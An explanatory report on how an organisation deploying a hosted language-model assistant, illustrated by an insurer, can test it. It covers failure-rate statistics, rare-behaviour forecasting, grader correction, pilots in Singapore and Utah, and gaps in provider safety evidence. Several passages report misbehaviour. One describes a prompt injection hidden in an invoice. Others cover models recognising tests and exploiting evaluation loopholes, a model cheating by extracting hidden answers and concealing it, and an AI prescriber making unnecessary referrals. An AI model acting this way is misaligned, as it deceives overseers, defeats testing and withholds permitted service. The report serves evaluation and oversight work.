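Suppose the insurer extends its assistant to handle a whole claim in 20 steps, such as finding the policy, checking dates and calculating the excess. If every step must succeed and errors are independent, the chance of completing the claim correctly is the success rate of one step raised to the power of 20.

| Success rate of each step | Chance that all 20 succeed |
|---|---|
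| 96% | 44% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

To keep the whole task's failure rate at 0.1%, each step could fail only about once in 20,000 attempts. Supporting that figure for a single step would take around 60,000 tests without a failure. Testing the whole task from start to finish would take 3,000, and would also catch faults that arise only when the steps interact.

Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying together the reliabilities of separate components without evidence that the components fail independently. In a chain where every step must succeed, errors that tend to occur together spoil fewer claims, so the table is too pessimistic. It is also too pessimistic if the system detects and corrects some of its errors. But shared errors make a second model less useful as a checker. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time and an independent checker misses 1% of its errors,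 one answer in 10,000 is wrong and undetected. If the checker tends to fail on the same questions and misses half of the errors, one answer in 200 is.

### When one failure is too many

The insurer can tolerate 200 wrong answers about cover each year, but other harms are much less acceptable. Suppose it decides that the assistant may reveal one customer's medical details to another no more than once in ten million conversations, or once in 50 years at its current volume. By the rule of three, the insurer would then need 30 million tests with no such disclosure, which is as many conversations as it has in 150 years.

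Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge of a program could conclude after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it would run for another t hours without failing is

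t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give even odds of another thousand. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see a billion, which takes about 114,000 years.

If the insurer counts conversations instead of hours, 3,000 clean tests give an even chance that the next 3,000 conversations will also be free of failures. The insurer handles that many in about five and a half days, and the chance of a whole year without a failure is only 1.5%. This doesn't matter for a harm the insurer accepts 200 times a year, but it makes the test almost useless for one that must never happen.

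Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers don't start from complete ignorance, and examine what besides testing might justify confidence. They conclude that combining different kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. If a development method has produced ten successful products and no failures, their formula gives the next one an 11/12 chance of success, or 92%, which is far too low for an aircraft. Building two versions of a program helps less than it seems to, because both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Kelly and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, although they rarely failed the other three.

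Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that the limit on testing is not fixed, because cheaper computers allow far more simulated testing than before. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the method of judging the results can be trusted. The insurer could generate 30 million conversations, but a grader that wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000 would raise 30,000 false alarms.

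Kaur examined eight sets of AI safety tests and similarly found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur proposes making each test more informative. An attack gives no evidence if it succeeds equally often against unsafe and acceptable systems. But in an illustrative calculation, one attempt at an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one gives as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts with a failure rate of 0.1%.

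Pan and colleagues likewise recommend concentrating tests on the conditions where failures are most likely or most severe, because random tests may rarely include them. The insurer cannot work out the failure rate in ordinary use from the results unless it also knows how often those conditions arise.

Some rare harms have a simpler solution. If the lookup tool can return only the logged-in customer's records, the assistant cannot use it to obtain anyone else's medical details, whatever it writes. The insurer then has to test an ordinary access control, which is much easier than testing a language model.

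### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate the risk of behaviours too rare to appear in a test. An ordinary test records only whether each answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, instead estimate the probability that a given question will produce the harmful behaviour, even if it has not done so yet. They call this the elicitation probability. It is tiny for most questions, and much of the risk comes from the few questions where it is highest.

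The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of every question in the test.
2. Convert each one into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of questions scoring at least that high.
4. Extend the line to estimate the worst question in a much larger number.

As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the tenth worst has an elicitation probability p of 0.01% and the worst has one of 1%. Going from the top 1% of questions to the top 0.1% halves −log p, which is the same as taking the square root of p. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in the number of questions takes the square root again. The worst of 10,000 questions would then have a probability of 10%, and the worst of 100,000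 about 32%. A test that asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably have found nothing.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the worst, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

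A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for an insurer. If the forecast is one privacy breach a year, the true rate could be ten a year or one every ten years. Such a forecast would still help the insurer distinguish a harm it should expect this year from one it should expect once in a thousand years.

The first step can also be expensive. Most of the experiments calculated the probability of one particular harmful text directly from the model's probabilities for each token, which not every API returns. A deployer who can't get these probabilities has to send each request many times. Jones and colleagues did this with 10,000 requests, sampling at least 100 answers to each. They predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and were correct in 75% of cases. They suggest saving money by ending the sampling early for requests that are unlikely to be among the worst.

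The forecast depends on test questions and real questions coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied the number of questions but not the kind. They also note that with only ten questions, chance can affect the line, and that a small test may miss the extreme cases. If the insurer tests its assistant on messages from a quiet spring and a flood follows in the autumn, thousands of customers will ask about situations that the test hardly covered. People who want to misuse the assistant will also change their questions until something works, so a line fitted to their earlier attempts may underestimate the risk.

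## How do organisations test a model they cannot inspect?

An organisation can test a hosted model by sending it inputs and judging the outputs, without knowing anything about its weights. Engineers call this black-box testing, and most deployers have no other way to test the model itself.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs. An auditor with only an API has to guess which inputs might make the model fail. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to produce a harmful answer, study the model's internal activity, and retrain the model slightly to see whether harmful abilities resurface. With the developer's documents, the auditor can learn how the model was trained and choose tests to match.

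The insurer can reply that it is making a much narrower claim than such an audit would, because it only has to know how often its assistant wrongly promises cover to policyholders. It can estimate that rate from a random sample of its customers' questions, just as a pollster can estimate an election result without knowing why people vote as they do. This argument is weaker for attacks, because attackers don't choose their questions at random, and for harms too rare to turn up in a sample.

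The insurer can also inspect its own search, system prompt and tools. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, which summarises a testing pilot in Singapore, recommends checking these intermediate steps as well as the final answers. It calls this necessary for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

### Before any customer sees an answer

The insurer would normally start with real questions from its own business whose correct answers its claims staff have agreed on. It would send them through the whole production system, because all of it affects the answers customers receive. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), written for risk managers in banking, extends the test to human review, fallbacks and the surrounding business process.

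Testing this way produces a failure rate and a log of how each failure happened. If the assistant gets the burst-pipe question wrong, the log shows whether the search missed the relevant clause or the model misread it. The insurer can fix its own search, but if the model misread the clause, the insurer can only change the prompt, add a check or choose another model.

The test set leaves out questions that nobody has asked yet. It may also misrepresent how people will phrase familiar questions, because customers wrote those past messages to human staff and may send a chatbot something much shorter, such as "pipe burst covered?"

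Sending each question several times shows which answers are unstable. Informa Connect warns that an average can hide the run that matters, for example when 19 generated reports read well and the twentieth omits a company that it had to name. The article cites Gerhard, Gombert and colleagues (2026), who tested a bank's customer-support avatar using semantic entropy, a measure of how far repeated answers differ in meaning. One common version sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and calculates

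H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group. If all 20 answers say the damage is covered, H is 0. If one disagrees, H is 0.20, and if they split evenly, it is 0.69. A consistently wrong assistant also scores 0, so this measure can direct staff to doubtful questions but can't clear the others.

Repeated queries don't cover other wordings, but metamorphic testing does. The tester changes a question in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, then checks for that effect:

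- Rephrasing the burst-pipe question should not change the decision.
- Moving the burst to a date after the policy expired should change "covered" to "not covered".
- Raising the excess from $250 to $500 should reduce the payment on a large claim by $250.

The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer to any of these questions. If two answers break the expected relation, at least one is wrong. The method misses errors that preserve the relation, such as when the model misreads an exclusion the same way in every wording.

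Even if the assistant answers "covered" in 90% of runs whatever the wording, single answers to two different wordings will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so the insurer has to compare several runs of each wording. Five may be too few. In Żatuchin's simulations of brand recommendations, five runs detected even a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs.

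In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or programs write inputs designed to make the system fail. For example, a tester could upload a plumber's invoice containing a hidden instruction to confirm that the claim is covered. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in material the model has to read. Red-teaming produces a list of weaknesses to repair, but it does not show how often the system fails. A red team that finds nothing may have tried the wrong attacks.

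Many conversations go beyond one question, so the insurer can test longer exchanges by having a second model play the customer. The insurer gives that model a set of facts, a goal and perhaps instructions to be bad-tempered, then grades the whole transcript. This can reveal that the assistant gives in on the fourth request or forgets that the customer mentioned a lodger. But a simulated customer may be clearer and more patient than a real one, and may not leave out important details as a real customer might.

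### With real customers

Shadow running lets the insurer test the assistant on live questions at little risk. The assistant drafts an answer to each incoming message, but the customer sees only the staff's answer. At 200,000 conversations a year, the insurer would collect about 3,850 drafts a week, more than the 3,000 clean tests it needs to support its 0.1% limit. Someone has to compare each draft with the staff's answer and decide which was right when they differ, because staff make mistakes too. Shadow running also can't show how customers respond to the assistant. After the first message, the conversation follows the staff's answer, so the assistant is never tested on confusion its own answers would have caused.

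A staged release exposes only a small share of customers to the model at first. If the insurer sends 5% of conversations to the assistant for four weeks, the assistant will handle about 770. With a true failure rate of 1%, it would make about eight wrong promises, costing roughly $4,000, compared with about $77,000 if it handled every conversation. However, the smaller sample also gives the insurer less information. Even if it finds no failures in all 770 conversations, it can only rule out failure rates above 0.39%.

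Once the assistant is live, staff can keep reviewing a random sample of its conversations. The sample has to be random because complaints give a one-sided picture. A customer who was wrongly told that a loss was covered will complain when the claim fails, but one who was wrongly told it wasn't covered may never claim. The insurer should still read every complaint, but keep those cases separate from the random sample when it calculates the failure rate.

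### When another model marks the answers

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so many organisations have another language model grade them. Human review and grading by a model were the two most popular methods in the Singapore pilot, and AI Verify Foundation concludes that human review alone will not scale. It also says that simpler alternatives sometimes exist. For example, an ordinary program can check a payment calculation.

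A grader makes two kinds of error, since it clears some bad answers and flags some good ones. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader catches, and c the share of good answers that it clears. The share of all answers it flags, q, is then

q = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, which they call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Suppose the insurer's grader catches 90% of failures, clears 98% of good answers and flags 3% of all answers. The implied failure rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.01 ÷ 0.88, which is about 1.1%. In 3,000 answers, the grader would flag 90 and miss about three failures. Of the 90 flagged, about 31 would be real failures and 59 would be false alarms.

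The correction depends heavily on c. If the grader clears 99% of good answers, the same 3% of flags implies a failure rate of 2.2%, and if it clears 97%, the implied rate is zero. If the insurer obtained the 98% by having the grader mark 1,000 answers that staff had judged good, the 95% confidence interval for c would run from about 96.9% to 98.8%, so the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to about 2%.

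This grader can't measure a failure rate of 0.1% on its own. It would flag about 63 of 3,000 answers at that rate and 60 if there were no failures, a difference far smaller than chance variation. A better plan is for staff to check everything the grader flags. False alarms then only take up staff time, and the insurer can divide the confirmed failures by 0.9 to allow for those the grader missed. If staff confirm none, the insurer needs about 3,330 answers, instead of 3,000, to support its limit.

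The insurer still has to find out whether the grader catches 90% of failures. Real failures are too rare to provide many examples, so staff may have to write wrong answers themselves and see how many the grader flags. The result will be too favourable if invented mistakes are easier to spot than real ones. Even if the grader catches 90 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 82% to 95%.

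Any such check will miss some errors, because the grader may fail on the same questions as the assistant. Informa Connect also points out that an answer can match its source when the source is wrong, for instance because the insurer forgot to replace last year's policy wording. The grader may be a hosted model too, and an update to it can change the measured failure rate even if the assistant stays the same. The insurer can keep a set of answers that people have marked and recheck the grader against it.

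### Does behaviour under test predict behaviour in use?

The assistant's failure rate can change even when the model doesn't, because customers start asking different questions. Suppose it fails on 1% of flood questions and 0.05% of all others. If flood questions make up 2% of the test set, the overall failure rate is about 0.07%, which is within the insurer's limit. If a wet autumn raises the share of flood questions from customers to 30%, the rate rises to about 0.34%, more than three times the limit. The insurer can prepare by estimating a failure rate for each type of question and recalculating the total as the mix changes. The test set will need plenty of flood questions for this, more than customers normally ask.

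#### Long sessions

A model may also behave differently late in a long session. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ContextEcho* with records of real sessions in which people used AI agents, mostly to write software. They copied the conversation at a chosen point, added a short unrelated question to the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. This left the original session unchanged, so they could repeat the test at many points. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure.

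Another model graded the answers from 0 to 3 according to how closely they kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant. For example, a model asked about its favourite programming language might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but answer "Python" after a long coding session. The gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session, so a positive gap means that the answers kept less of the usual manner after the real session.

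| Model | Gap on the 0–3 scale | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.20 | Extension in September 2026 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.00 | One point in one session |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 12 points in one session |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.17 | 57 sessions |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 0 | 12 points in one session |
| GPT-6 | About 0 | Extension in September 2026 |
| Command R7B | −0.15 | 12 points in one session |

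Claude Fable 5.1 fell between Opus 5 and GPT-6. In the main comparison, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30, and neither the developer nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted which ones. The shift appeared early rather than building up steadily, so a deployer might detect it without simulating thousands of turns. Compaction, in which the software summarises a long conversation to save space, made almost no difference on average.

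These numbers measure a change in style and don't show that long sessions make answers less accurate. Nearly all the models showed almost no gap on simple factual questions. Some Anthropic models also stopped following an instruction to return a single command with no introduction, and models from several other companies gave much longer answers. Either change could cause problems for an insurer whose software needs answers in a fixed format.

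The measured gap also depends on the grader. Ding and colleagues had models from five families grade the answers from the 57 sessions, and these graders disagreed about whether the average gap was positive or negative. They agreed that Haiku and GPT-5.5 shifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single figure in the table. The comparison is still limited, because all 23 models continued a session that a Claude model had produced, and nobody has tested how each behaves after a long session of its own.

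The copying method would suit the insurer well. The insurer could take real conversations of 20 or 30 turns, add a test question about cover to the end of each, and compare the failure rate with the rate when the same question opens a new conversation. If the rate is higher in the long conversations, a reminder of the rules partway through may help. In the coding sessions, one short inserted exchange restored the usual manner of nearly every model, although other inserted text worked about as well on some measures.

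#### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave well because the input looks like a test, in which case a good result may describe only how it behaves in tests. The International AI Safety Report 2026, to which more than 100 experts contributed, says it has become "more common for models to distinguish between test settings and real-world deployment". According to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, the report also says that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations.

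This is a bigger problem for laboratories that test for dangerous behaviour than for the insurer. A laboratory usually has to invent a scenario, such as an unguarded chance to steal data, and invented scenarios often contain clues that they are tests. The insurer can replay real requests. A model receives only the text and other data in the request, so if the insurer resends a customer's message with the same system prompt, documents and tool results, the model cannot tell the test from the original. Staff can introduce clues if they tidy up the spelling, use "Test Customer 14" as a name or connect the assistant to a dummy database with only three policies.

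Shadow running is a further check. Suppose the insurer finds three failures in 3,000 test questions and 12 in 3,000 live ones. If the true rates were equal, a gap that wide would occur only about 4% of the time. Test recognition could be the cause, but harder live questions are a likelier explanation. Running the live questions again in the test system would help to show which explanation is right. If the failures do not recur, the insurer should look for differences between the test system and the live one.

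Replaying requests can't test for harms that have never happened, because there is no real request to replay. For those, the insurer has to rely on invented scenarios or, better, restrict what the assistant can do.

### Singapore's testing pilot

Singapore has tried much of this on working products. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the national regulator for media and information technology, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation, each product had to be live or intended to go live, and an outside firm had to test the product itself, not just the underlying model.

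Deployers most often wanted to test accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules for their use, and content safety. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to test the content safety of products for external users. Nobody already had a suitable test set, so people and AI models had to write realistic, hostile and unusual cases. The insurer would also need new cases written, because it can't buy a test set for its own exclusions.

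Of the 17 products, 12 were for internal users, and most had a person involved in the process, so the lessons may transfer less well to an assistant that answers customers directly. The pilot's stated aims included collecting good practice but not measuring whether test results predicted failures after launch. Measuring this would require following the same products for months with the same definition of failure.

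In July 2025 the regulator extended the work to AI agents, data leakage and prompt injection through a Global AI Assurance Sandbox, as reported in Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents prompt injections* (2025). The OECD's entry for the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) still listed it as ongoing in May 2026. By then the sandbox had moved closer to the insurer's situation, as AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* lists finance and customer service among the sectors of its case studies.

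### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is running a staged release whose numbers are public. In October 2026 it approved a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), based on the company's announcement, describes three stages of decreasing oversight. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage,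 the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different review schedule, with daily reviews in the middle stage and weekly samples in the last. It also describes the middle stage as covering 500 patients, which could mean 600 in total, but the rule of three gives similar limits either way. The last column below shows the probability that a system that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 would reach each point without an incident.

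| Patients without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95%, or 1 in 34 | 90% |
| 500 | 0.60%, or 1 in 167 | 61% |
| 600 | 0.50%, or 1 in 201 | 55% |

Even these limits are too generous for serious side effects. During the first stage, two physicians must approve every prescription before a patient receives it, so a clean record shows only that the system and the physicians are safe together. Only the middle stage tests the system prescribing alone. If that stage has 400 patients, a clean record rules out rates above 0.75%.

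The agreement target is even looser. The company would meet it exactly with five disagreements in the first 100 cases, but the 95% confidence interval for the true disagreement rate would run from 1.6% to 11.3%. A disagreement may be harmless, since two different creams can both be reasonable choices.

Utah's older pilot suggests that physicians' agreement with an AI system is hard to interpret. Since January 2026, a system from Doctronic has handled prescription renewals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended in the first five months. When a physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals.

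The 97% is probably too high, because a second physician reviewed only the objections and might have objected to some of the approvals as well. According to slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but it also means the reviewers are an imperfect standard. A 95% target would be hard to meet if two competent physicians agreed only 91% of the time, and a system that met it might have learned to match its reviewers' habits.

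The system was also often too cautious. It passed 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 31% of those referrals unnecessary, or about 9% of all cases. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's AI office as welcoming this caution in a new system. A deployer that measured only wrong approvals would miss these unnecessary referrals.

The reviewers' independence matters too. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the first results, and the state has since started a third-party evaluation. One of the physicians overseeing the acne pilot is Nolla's chief medical adviser. The state also does some testing before approval. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires the applicant to provide a demonstration version that officials can try to break and a list of the cases it used in its own red-teaming.

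The strongest argument for the acne pilot is that little can go wrong with any one prescription. The system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne. A failure rate of 0.6% would be unacceptable for chemotherapy but may be tolerable for a cream that can irritate the skin. Like the insurer's access control, the restriction provides protection that data from a few hundred patients could not demonstrate statistically.

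The last stage depends most on the model staying the same. Suppose the system writes 2,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong in ways that patients don't notice. A 10% sample would include one of them on average, and about 35% of the time it would include none (0.9¹⁰). If Nolla changed the model at that point, the new version would start under this lighter review because of the previous version's record, unless the state sent it back to the first stage. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised a similar concern about the older pilot. According to TechTarget, she warned that once a customer has accepted a tool, vendors may change it significantly without facing the same scrutiny again.

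## How far can a deployer rely on the provider's safety evidence?

Most providers test a model before releasing it and publish some of the results, usually in a system card or model card, a document that describes the model, the tests and the scores. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than 200 pages and OpenAI's card for GPT-5 has 40. The GPT-5 card gives the model's score on each category of harmful request, and Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro compares that model's refusals with those of the previous model.

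Before the insurer can use such a score in its own assessment, three things have to be true:

- The provider names the exact snapshot it evaluated.
- The host serves the insurer that snapshot, with the filters and other software that surrounded it in the test.
- The insurer's configuration and use resemble the test.

The first two make up the chain of custody, a checkable link from a published evaluation to the exact system that answers customers. Police use the same term for evidence, where a laboratory's report on a blood sample is worth little if nobody can show whose blood it was.

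The third condition often fails even when the chain is intact. Providers run their tests without the insurer's system prompt, policy documents or lookup tool, and mostly on other kinds of request. A model with a higher safety score can even be less suitable for the insurer. If a provider makes its model more cautious about drugs, its safety score may rise, but the assistant may then refuse to tell a customer whether her travel policy covers an accidental overdose.

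### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts that serve models from several developers, to find out how much of the chain an outsider can check. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, records of changes and the link between safety tests and the model on sale, plus four for hosts only. One person answered them all from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the source, date and wording of more than 270 pieces of evidence.

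They also tried to trace each provider's latest safety evaluation to the model then being sold. They counted the trace as complete only if the evaluation named a unique version, customers could still call that version through the API, and the document gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No provider met all three conditions.

| What the Scorecard looked for | Providers, out of nine |
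|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| A public record of changes | 8 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 |
| Terms of service that permit benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A record of changes that flags those affecting safety | 2 |
| An evaluation that names the snapshot tested | 1, in part |
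| A way for outsiders to link an API response to its evaluation | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a particular model version | 0 |

Providers do a good deal of safety testing and publish much of it, but they leave out the information needed to link the results to the product.

Only one person scored the providers, which is a weakness in the study. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not rescore the providers from scratch, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. Small differences in the ranking, such as OpenAI's 23 points against Cohere's 22, are therefore unreliable. Having a single rater matters less for the zeros in the table, because one counterexample would overturn a zero and Abraham and Bucknall searched the documents for counterexamples before accepting each one. However, the zeros describe only what is public, and a large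 customer may get more from its provider under a confidential contract.

### Why the GPT-5 system card is not enough

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 as an example because it is among the best-documented models they examined. OpenAI's system card gives separate safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". These are names for product lines, and the system behind each can change. API customers can choose a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't identify the snapshot that produced the scores.

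An insurer might well be right to guess that OpenAI tested the snapshot that carries the launch date, but it couldn't confirm this. OpenAI's usage policies don't help, because they apply to the whole service and not to particular versions.

Anthropic comes closest to solving the naming problem. Since its Claude 4.6 models, it has documented each model identifier as fixed, and it states in the Opus 4.7 card that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit because some figures for dangerous abilities are the highest that any of several internal versions reached, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest figure is a sensible way to look for the worst a model could do, since it is more likely to overstate the danger than understate it, but these figures don't measure the model that customers use.

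Naming the snapshot exactly does not prove that the second condition holds. The API returns a model name with each answer it sends to the insurer's software, but the provider or host supplies that name, and the insurer has to take it on trust.

A deployer using an outside host also needs to check how the host stores the model's weights. Hosts often save memory by storing weights with fewer digits (quantization), which can change the model's answers. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the number format it uses for each model. It serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the format. A safety score for gpt-oss-120b may therefore describe one host's version better than another's.

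Testing the provider's public chatbot is no substitute. Seven of the nine providers run one, and none discloses which dated snapshot it uses.

### Who may check the provider's results

If the provider's documents aren't enough to assess the model's safety, independent testers could evaluate the model as customers receive it, though six of the nine providers have terms that may hinder this.

Cohere's terms restrict benchmarking most clearly, prohibiting use of the service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Cohere also scored 22 of the 35 points that applied to it, the highest share of any provider, so a company can publish a lot about its models while limiting what others may find out. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI don't ban benchmarking by name. Their terms restrict using the service to build or support competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think a provider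 could interpret that broadly enough to cover benchmarking. They count both kinds of term as restrictions, so the "six of nine" figure reflects how a cautious lawyer would read the terms, not how many providers ban benchmarking outright.

This risk has some precedent. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

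An insurer that tests its own assistant is not building a rival model, so most of these terms probably allow the testing, but the insurer should get that confirmed in writing. The terms do more harm to researchers who might test many models and publish the results for every insurer to use. Abraham and Bucknall propose protecting these researchers with a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking done for research, auditing or public oversight.

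### A second review, with live tests

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reached a similar conclusion with a different sample of seven developers and six hosts. It assessed whether public documents identify the version evaluated, show customers which version they are getting, and explain when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or limits the older safety claims. None of the 13 companies fully met this standard.

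The paper adds four small tests of live systems, which show why the missing link matters:

- Some answers steered the user towards something safer without refusing. A safety test that only counts refusals would put these answers in the wrong category.
- DeepSeek V3 behaved differently depending on which service was running it.
- A single deployment behaved differently in different languages.
- Answers varied over 30 days of repeated questions, even with randomness reduced as far as the settings allowed.

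Four probes can't show how common such differences are, and the paper presents them only as illustrations. They do show that a deployer that finds one lacks the information to explain it. Suppose the insurer's assistant is more generous to customers who write in Spanish. The model may always have done this, a filter may treat Spanish differently, or the host may have changed something last week. Unless the insurer can link its assistant to a particular evaluated version, it can't tell which explanation is right or whether the provider's tests covered Spanish.

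### Can outside assessors fill the gap?

Someone working inside the provider could see much of what the insurer cannot. Several organisations now do this work, and the terms on which they do it have changed quickly.

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave it access to the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR tried to measure how long a software task the model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. The model sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number a robust measurement.

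The evaluation shows that a headline score can depend heavily on a decision about marking. METR also reports that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, so an insurer that uses the model should check the log of what the assistant did with its tools rather than rely on the assistant's own account. But the insurer cannot estimate from the evaluation how often the model would misread a policy exclusion.

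METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight".

#### What the public version left out

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026), examines Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

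Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because of the safeguards or the training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and after reading them, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

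A deployer who had read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. This is one case at one company, but it is unusually direct evidence that a published safety document can give a better impression than the full version does.

Sometimes the provider doesn't know about a weakness either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, and revised its view of one category of chemical and biological risk as a result. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so no system card could have warned customers about it while it lasted.

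The report's subject limits its usefulness to the insurer more than the missing examples do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is about catastrophes, such as a model undermining its developers' control or helping someone make a weapon. It argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use them than when Anthropic uses them internally, and it describes at length how the company monitors internal use. Better internal monitoring would not stop the insurer's assistant from promising to pay for a gradual leak.

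#### Assessors with a desk at the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a closer arrangement, which began that October. Six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they have company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the METR staff publish. It can require narrow redactions, however. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

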